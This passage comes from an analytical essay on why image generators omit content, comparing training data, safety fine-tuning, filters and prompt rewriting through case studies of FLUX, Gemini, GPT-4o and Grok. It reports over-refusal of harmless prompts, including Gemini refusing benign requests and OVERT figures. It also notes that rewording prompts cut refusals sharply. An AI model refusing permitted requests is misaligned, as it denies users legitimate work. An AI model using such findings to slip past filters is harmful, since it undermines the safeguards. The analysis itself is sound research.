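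California's AB 2013 also requires developers to publish information about their training data. Black Forest Labs' *Training Data Disclosure* (2026), revised in June, confirms that the company uses data-labelling services and paid contractors. The listed uses of its datasets include supporting RL and, as a separate item, developing and testing safety mitigations. This might mean that the RL was for quality and the safety work relied on other methods, but the listed activities could equally overlap. The disclosure covers the FLUX family as a whole, so it doesn't establish which models went through RL.

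The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group at Trinity College Dublin, grades the EU summaries. AIAL's *FLUX.3* (2026) gives Black Forest Labs 76% for transparency and 59% for usefulness. The section on synthetic and other data received 89% for transparency but only 50% for usefulness. The data-processing section, which includes the removal of illegal content, received 22% for usefulness.

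AIAL grades a summary against the Commission's template, with particular attention to what copyright holders need. Black Forest Labs could therefore get a perfect score without revealing anything about its rewards. More complete answers could still show how much of a restriction might come from the data.

### How one model's safety training could reach the next

Black Forest Labs reports training FLUX 3 partly on pictures generated by FLUX.1, FLUX.2 and unreleased internal FLUX models. The company says synthetic data supported fine-tuning, safety research and the development of new capabilities. Since FLUX.2 had been through safety fine-tuning, its restrictions could have entered FLUX 3's training data, though Black Forest Labs hasn't reported that this happened.

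To see how it would work, suppose an older generator had lost most of its ability to draw wounds as a side effect of other safety training. Asked for them, it now draws them only 5% of the time. Its developer uses the prompts and the resulting pictures to train a new generator. If these make up 30% of the new training pictures whose captions mention wounds, and 90% of the other 70% really show them, the overall share is

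$$0.7 \times 90\% + 0.3 \times 5\% = 64.5\%$$

Without the synthetic pictures, it would have been 90%. A new generator that reproduced its training data faithfully would leave out the wounds about a third of the time, even before any safety training of its own.

The effect of the synthetic pictures depends on their captions. If the developer keeps the original prompts as captions, the new generator is repeatedly trained on bloodless pictures paired with the word "wounds", which is how supervised safety fine-tuning works. If another model writes new captions that describe what the pictures show, the word keeps its meaning. The synthetic pictures would then make wounds rarer in the dataset, but they wouldn't teach the generator to ignore requests for wounds.

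Friedrich and colleagues' experiments offer weak support for this kind of inheritance. Their model produced fewer unsafe images after training on filtered images from older generators than after training on filtered real images from the web. Restrictions in those generators could explain some of the gap, but generated and real images differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate that cause.

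Synthetic data could also have the opposite effect. Black Forest Labs' internal models may include versions without safety training, and safety research can require unsafe examples, such as the rejected pictures in preference pairs. The company used output from the internal models "selectively", but the template doesn't require it to explain how it selected the pictures or what share of the data they made up.

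Filters on a hosted service could also affect later models through user data. Black Forest Labs says it may have trained FLUX 3 on API customers' interactions with its models, unless they opted out. Its hosted services filter violence and gore. If the company collected only images that had passed those filters, the kinds of images they blocked would be rarer in the next model's training data.

Inherited restrictions would make it harder to distinguish missing content from suppressed content. If FLUX 3 rarely drew something because FLUX.2's pictures had left it out, the content would be partly missing from FLUX 3, even though FLUX.2's post-training originally caused the omission. Comparing FLUX 3 before and after its own safety training wouldn't detect this. Both versions would have learned from the same synthetic pictures, so the restriction would appear to come from the training data. To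 measure it, Black Forest Labs would have to train another version without those pictures.

### From a method's name to its effect

Even a developer that described its RL as safety training could publish a model card like Google's and disclose almost nothing about how much the training reduced unsafe output. In the earlier calculations for ideal reward training, equally strong training removed almost 20 percentage points of unsafe output from one generator but only 2 from another, which had produced little unsafe output to begin with.

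A developer may have done safety training even if its document doesn't mention any. Google describes its mitigations as "not limited to" the six it lists, and a technical report may leave out work that a separate safety team did. A company might also heavily restrict what its generator produces by training it to favor bright, attractive pictures, and have no reason to describe that training as a restriction.

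Publishing the reward would help outsiders, but they would still have to predict how training on it changed the model. Violation rates from before and after the safety training would be more informative and would reveal less about the company's methods. Google may already have similar figures, since Google DeepMind says it ran automated and human evaluations continuously during and after the training of Gemini 3 Pro Image to monitor the model's progress.

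## What outside observation of deployed generators shows

Someone who has neither the weights nor the developer's internal figures can only send requests to a service and look at what comes back. For the battlefield painting, the result might be a refusal, an error or a picture without wounds, and several causes could produce each of these. How far a result favours one cause over another depends on how likely it is under each:

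$$\frac{P(\text{suppressed} \mid \text{result})}{P(\text{blocked} \mid \text{result})} = \frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{suppressed})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{blocked})} \times \frac{P(\text{suppressed})}{P(\text{blocked})}$$

Suppose a service would return a bloodless painting 90% of the time whether fine-tuning had suppressed wounds or a chat model was rewriting the prompt. The first ratio on the right is then 1, so even a hundred bloodless paintings would leave the user as unsure as before. If the user then sends the same prompt straight to the generator, a wound might appear 2% of the time under suppression and 60% of the time under rewriting. Seeing a wound would favour rewriting by 30 to 1. Contrasts like this can rule out some explanations, but they seldom establish one, because another cause would usually produce the same contrast.

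### What each kind of result can mean

A written refusal usually comes from the chat model, and could result from its post-training, its written instructions, or a prompt filter. The refusal provides almost no evidence about the generator, which probably never ran, although a chat model can also write an apology after a filter has discarded a finished picture. The stated reason for the refusal is also unreliable, because the chat model may have no information about which filter intervened.

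An error that arrives after the usual drawing time, or a picture that starts to appear and then vanishes, suggests that an output filter rejected what the generator drew. Either sign makes it less likely that the chat model refused, that a filter blocked the prompt, or that the generator can't draw the requested content, although the output filter might have mistaken a red cloak for blood. Error messages rarely show which safeguard acted. *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (Hoag, Modas and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 commercial generators, whose error codes identified a refusal only as "content moderation". A blocked name, a prompt classifier or an image classifier could have triggered the same code.

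Of the results an outside observer might see, a silently softened image has the most possible causes. It could come from the training data, post-training, prompt rewriting, steering during sampling, or software that edits the finished picture. *ReVision* (2026) introduces a technique of this last kind, which replaces unacceptable concepts after generation. People shown a sample of the unedited pictures recognised the sensitive content in 96% of their judgements, so the generator had drawn it clearly. A user of a service with this technique would see only the edited version and might conclude that the generator couldn't draw the original.

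Comparing an app with its API (the interface through which other programs send requests) can help show where a restriction comes from. If the API returns images of wounds, the app doesn't, and both use the same weights, the difference probably comes from the app's chat model or filters. But the developer may serve different versions of a model under one name. If neither the app nor the API returns such images, that doesn't show that the weights are responsible, because both may use the same filter.

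If a restriction appears overnight and the developer hasn't announced a new model, the most likely causes are a new filter threshold, blocklist or instruction to the chat model. Data filtering is unlikely, because changing the pretraining data normally means training another model. Post-training is harder to rule out, because a developer can fine-tune a model in advance and swap the weights without changing its name, and some safety fine-tuning runs, such as SAGE's, are very short.

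Finally, a service might fail on every related request, for example by drawing no wounds on soldiers, surgery patients or martyrs, whatever the wording or language. That pattern rules out a simple list of banned words and makes a prompt filter less likely. It fits missing or suppressed content, but also an output filter or steering, which respond to the picture itself. A single clear wound shows that the generator can draw wounds, but repeated failures are weaker evidence that it can't. A generator that draws wounds in 3% of attempts will fail 20 times in a row 54% of the time ($0.97^{20}$) and 100 times in a row about 5% of the time.

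### Refusals of harmless requests

In *OVERT*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured over-refusal in four generators, one of which they accessed by two routes. They used a language model to write harmless prompts that sounded risky, in nine categories such as violence, privacy and copyright. They then gave each prompt to another model, Chameleon-7B, eight times and kept the prompts it refused often enough. That left 4,600 prompts, and they used 1,800 of them in the tests. They also made 1,785 harmful counterparts.

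| System | Refused, harmless prompts | Refused, harmless violence prompts | Refused, harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3, ChatGPT website | 51.7% | 34.0% | 76.3% |
| FLUX1.1 [pro] | 35.9% | 86.5% | 54.6% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 32.5% | 48.6% |
| DALL·E 3, API | 18.5% | 15.0% | 57.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0% | 1.5% | 3.0% |

Cheng and colleagues chose prompts likely to provoke refusals, so ordinary users would see far fewer of them, as with OpenAI's red-team tests. The systems that refused more of the harmful prompts also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones.

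The violence column is the closest to the battlefield painting. Cheng and colleagues attribute FLUX1.1 [pro]'s high refusal rate there to an external checker that examines finished pictures and blacks out the ones it flags. If the checker was responsible, the generator had produced pictures that were flagged as violent, which suggests it had not lost the ability to draw violence. They ran the model at its lowest safety tolerance, presumably the strictest setting, so it might have refused less at the default.

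DALL·E 3's refusal rates differed between the website and the API. The gap was widest for harmless prompts about private individuals, of which the website refused 88.0% and the API 7.5%. For self-harm, the rates were almost the same, at 10.0% and 9.0%. Cheng and colleagues speculate that the website used the same filters with stricter policies, but refusals by ChatGPT itself could explain the gap equally well. In either case, if both routes used the same DALL·E 3 weights, the generator's safety training didn't cause the gap.

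Rewording prompts gives another clue about whether a system refuses because of the prompt's words or the resulting picture. When Cheng and colleagues had a language model rephrase harmless prompts that touched on illegal activities, refusals fell from 74% to 3% on the DALL·E 3 website and from 48% to 2% for Imagen 3, but only from 72.5% to 46% for FLUX1.1 [pro]. That fits the first two systems reacting to words and FLUX1.1 [pro] reacting to pictures. However, the rephrased prompts kept the original meaning only 44% of the time, so some of the drop in refusals came from asking for something else.

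Cheng and colleagues tested the generators and their filters together. They counted a refusal only if the system returned no picture or a black one, so a picture of a bloodless battlefield would have counted as a success. They deliberately left safety fine-tuning out of their evaluation.

Their figures for harmful prompts still allow a rough look at the generators. Three vision-language models judged whether each returned picture was harmful, and a "safe response" was either a refusal or a picture that most of them judged harmless. The share of harmless pictures among those returned is therefore

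$$\frac{\text{safe responses} - \text{refusals}}{100\% - \text{refusals}}$$

This share is $(19.5 - 3.0)/97.0$, or 17%, for Stable Diffusion 3.5, which Cheng and colleagues describe as having no integrated safety alignment. It is also about 17% for Imagen 3 and FLUX1.1 [pro], and 24% for DALL·E 3 through the API. If safety training had strongly suppressed harmful content in the commercial generators, their shares would probably have been much higher than Stable Diffusion's.

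This is weak evidence against strong suppression, because the returned pictures aren't a fair sample. For example, the commercial services refused nearly every harmful sexual prompt, so the comparison provides almost no evidence about that category. Stable Diffusion's 17% is also a useful baseline for softened images. Even a generator with no known safety training sometimes returns a harmless picture for a harmful prompt, perhaps because it followed the prompt badly.

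### Famous characters, faces and logos

In March 2026, Hoag and colleagues, most of them at Sony AI, sent 1,809 prompts to 11 commercial and three open-weight generators. The prompts covered 201 fictional characters, celebrities and company logos, either naming the subject or only describing its appearance. The open-weight models, run without any service around them, refused no prompts. The commercial generators' refusal rates ranged from about 1% for Stability AI's models to about 50% for Amazon's Titan Image G2.

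Every model produced recognisable subjects for more than 10% of prompts, and six did so for more than 40%. But this rate counts a refused prompt as one that produced nothing recognisable, so a strict filter lowers it whatever the generator can do. Dividing by the share of prompts that weren't refused corrects for this:

$$P(\text{recognisable} \mid \text{picture returned}) = \frac{\text{recognisable pictures as a share of all prompts}}{1 - \text{refusal rate}}$$

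Amazon's two models and Runway's Gen-4 Image refused about 80% of the prompts that named the subject and produced a recognisable subject for 15–20% of them. At least three quarters of the pictures they did return therefore showed the requested subject. Most of those were logos, which the three services rarely refused. In the other categories, they refused nearly every request by name, and this heavy blocking left hardly any pictures from which an audit could judge what the generator had learned.

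Celebrities followed a different pattern. They had the second-lowest refusal rate of the five categories, and yet the generators produced recognisable celebrities least often. Hoag and colleagues illustrate the contrast with one logo, one character and one actor, each requested 56 times:

| Subject | Refused | Recognisable | Picture returned, not recognisable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple logo | 4 | 34 | 18 |
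| Wonder Woman | 15 | 40 | 1 |
| Daniel Craig | 7 | 19 | 30 |

Refusals can't explain most of the failures to draw Craig. Hoag and colleagues suggest that developers may have removed celebrities from the training data (missing content), trained models to forget their faces (suppressed content), or altered faces in finished pictures (blocked content). A simpler possible explanation is the wording of the prompts. Half of the 56 described Craig without naming him, in terms that would fit many men with dark hair and blue eyes, and those prompts could account for as many as 28 of the 30 unrecognisable pictures.

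The services refused requests for well-known subjects only 1.2 times as often as requests for lesser-known ones, but recognisable pictures of well-known subjects were 1.7 times as common. The difference in pictures may be partly due to the training data, where lesser-known subjects probably appear less often and some may be missing. But the detector that judged the pictures was also an AI model, and it may recognise famous subjects more easily. It was right about only 68% of the pictures in a labelled test.

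Hoag and colleagues acknowledge that showing how much the guardrails lower these rates would take a controlled experiment with them switched on and off. Usually only the developer can run such an experiment.

### Gemini's pictures of people, February 2024

Google added image generation to its Gemini app in early February 2024 and paused the feature for pictures of people about three weeks later. Critics had complained that the tool misrepresented the race of historical figures, as Morris reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (2024).

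Prabhakar Raghavan (2024), a Google senior vice president, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. He wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had failed to account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. He said the model had also become "way more cautious" over time than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts entirely.

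The competing explanation is that software rewrote users' prompts to add demographic details. CXOToday's *Google Pauses Images on Gemini* blames "hardcoding under the hood", which could refer to prompt rewriting but is weak evidence for it. The explanation is still plausible because ChatGPT already rewrote prompts for DALL·E 3 in this way.

Raghavan's word "tuned" fits both accounts, because Google could have tuned the weights of Imagen 2, which made the pictures, the weights of the chat model, or only the written instructions. His wording slightly suggests that the change was in the app, because he describes Google tuning a feature built on Imagen 2 and distinguishes the app from Google's "underlying AI models". General reward training is an unlikely cause, since it tends to reduce variety unless the reward favours it. Fine-tuning on deliberately diverse pictures remains possible.

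Someone could have tested this by sending the same historical prompts straight to Imagen 2. Accurate pictures would have suggested that the app's rewriting had caused the errors. If the errors remained, the generator was the more likely cause, provided no other software was also rewriting those prompts.

The refusals were a separate fault with a different likely cause. Cheng and colleagues cite a report that Gemini rejected requests for pictures of white people while accepting similar requests for other groups. A gap in the training data is unlikely to explain this, because a generator that has never learned something doesn't write a refusal. Over-cautious training of the chat model, its instructions or a prompt filter could each explain it. The pause is a simple example of blocking, since Gemini stopped producing images of people overnight although Imagen 2 could presumably still generate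 them.

### OpenAI's narrower rules, March 2025

OpenAI relaxed several restrictions when it launched GPT-4o's image generator. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, Joanne Jang, who then led work on model behaviour at OpenAI, described a shift from blanket refusals in sensitive areas to rules aimed at preventing real-world harm.

In one of Jang's examples, the model had refused to edit photographs to make a person look heavier, which implied that being heavy was offensive. Jang attributes the refusals to a lack of clear guidelines. An outsider who saw only the refusals might have guessed instead that the generator was bad at changing bodies or that OpenAI had trained it not to.

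The opt-out list for public figures shows even more clearly that policy alone can change what a service produces. Suppose two actors are equally famous and one of them asks OpenAI not to depict her. If the service then refuses to draw her but still draws the other, the difference comes from the list, not from a change to the generator. OpenAI also wanted to allow educational and cultural uses of hate symbols and refuse harmful ones. That distinction depends on why someone wants the picture, so a chat model that can read the whole conversation is better placed to make it than a generator.

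Policy explains only part of what changed. Jang also credits "more precise technical levers", and OpenAI introduced the new rules together with a new generator. A user who found that ChatGPT drew something in April that it wouldn't draw in February couldn't tell whether the cause was the rules, the filters or the model.

Some refusals seemed to contradict the policy. The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI still blocked artists' names in prompts but allowed the styles of studios. Users made large numbers of pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company, but ChatGPT sometimes refused such requests, citing copyright. The successful pictures rule out missing content as the cause and make strong suppression very unlikely. Since the written policy apparently allowed the style, the remaining explanations are that a chat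 model or a filter was stricter than the policy.

### Grok's restrictions, January 2026

The Decoder contrasted OpenAI's approach with that of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, whose Grok chatbot placed almost no restrictions on pictures at the time. In late December 2025, xAI added a button for editing pictures on X, Musk's social network. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.'s and X.AI LLC's compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) reports that xAI began investigating non-consensual sexual imagery on 28 December.

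The restrictions came in steps. The Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026) quotes a letter in which the companies' lawyers say that stronger safeguards for minors, including input filters, began around 4 January. Around 9 January, xAI limited image generation to paying users. TechSpot reports that this blocked only free users' requests in public replies to Grok, and that the desktop site and standalone app still allowed editing.

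The broader restriction followed on 14 January, when X announced measures to stop the Grok account from editing pictures of real people in revealing clothing. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) confirms the date, as does the Associated Press report *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* (Kurtenbach, 2026), which also describes investigations and bans by several governments. According to the lawyers' letter, further safeguards for real people were in place worldwide by 20 January.

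The announcement came 17 days after the start of xAI's investigation. Service controls are the more likely explanation for such a fast response, because a company can change them in hours. Retraining is also possible, since a company with xAI's computing power could fine-tune and test a model within two weeks.

The form of the restrictions is much better evidence. DW reported that X said it would block users from generating such pictures in places where they are illegal. A generator's weights don't normally depend on where the user lives or whether they pay, so location and subscription rules almost certainly came from the service.

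The restrictions also differed between products. The Privacy Commissioner's timeline shows that xAI had used the same model, Grok Imagine, in the Grok account, in Grok on X and in the standalone app since July 2025. On 15 January, the Associated Press found that free users could still edit pictures through the button on X and through Grok's own website and app. If xAI had changed the model's weights, the change should have reached all these products, unless xAI had begun running different versions of the model in different products.

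AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) measured the effect on X. In a sample of 20,000 pictures from the Grok account between 25 December and 1 January, about half showed people in minimal attire. By 13–14 January, the share was below 10%. Grok's website and app could still produce far more explicit pictures than Grok on X.

Most of that fall therefore came before, or just as, X announced the broader restriction, so the earlier measures may have caused much of it. The limit to paying users also changed who made requests. If the people who left had made most of the sexualised requests, the share would have fallen even if Grok still accepted the same proportion of them. The results also depend heavily on the sample. Desmarais (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images*, reports another mid-January analysis, in which an overwhelming majority of user-generated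 Grok content showed nudity or sexual activity.

Later tests found that the restrictions were incomplete. Nine reporters tested Grok for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) and found that it still sometimes made sexualised images of people, even when they warned that the subjects hadn't consented. On 9 March, the Dutch foundation Offlimits used Grok to produce a sexualised video of a real person. The Amsterdam court found that the companies hadn't shown that their measures worked, and on 26 March it ordered xAI to stop generating and distributing such images in the Netherlands.

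These results show that xAI had not completely removed the ability from every version of its generator, but it may have partly suppressed it. If xAI had also fine-tuned Grok Imagine in January to make these pictures less likely, reporters and auditors would have seen much the same mixture of refusals, harmless pictures and failures.
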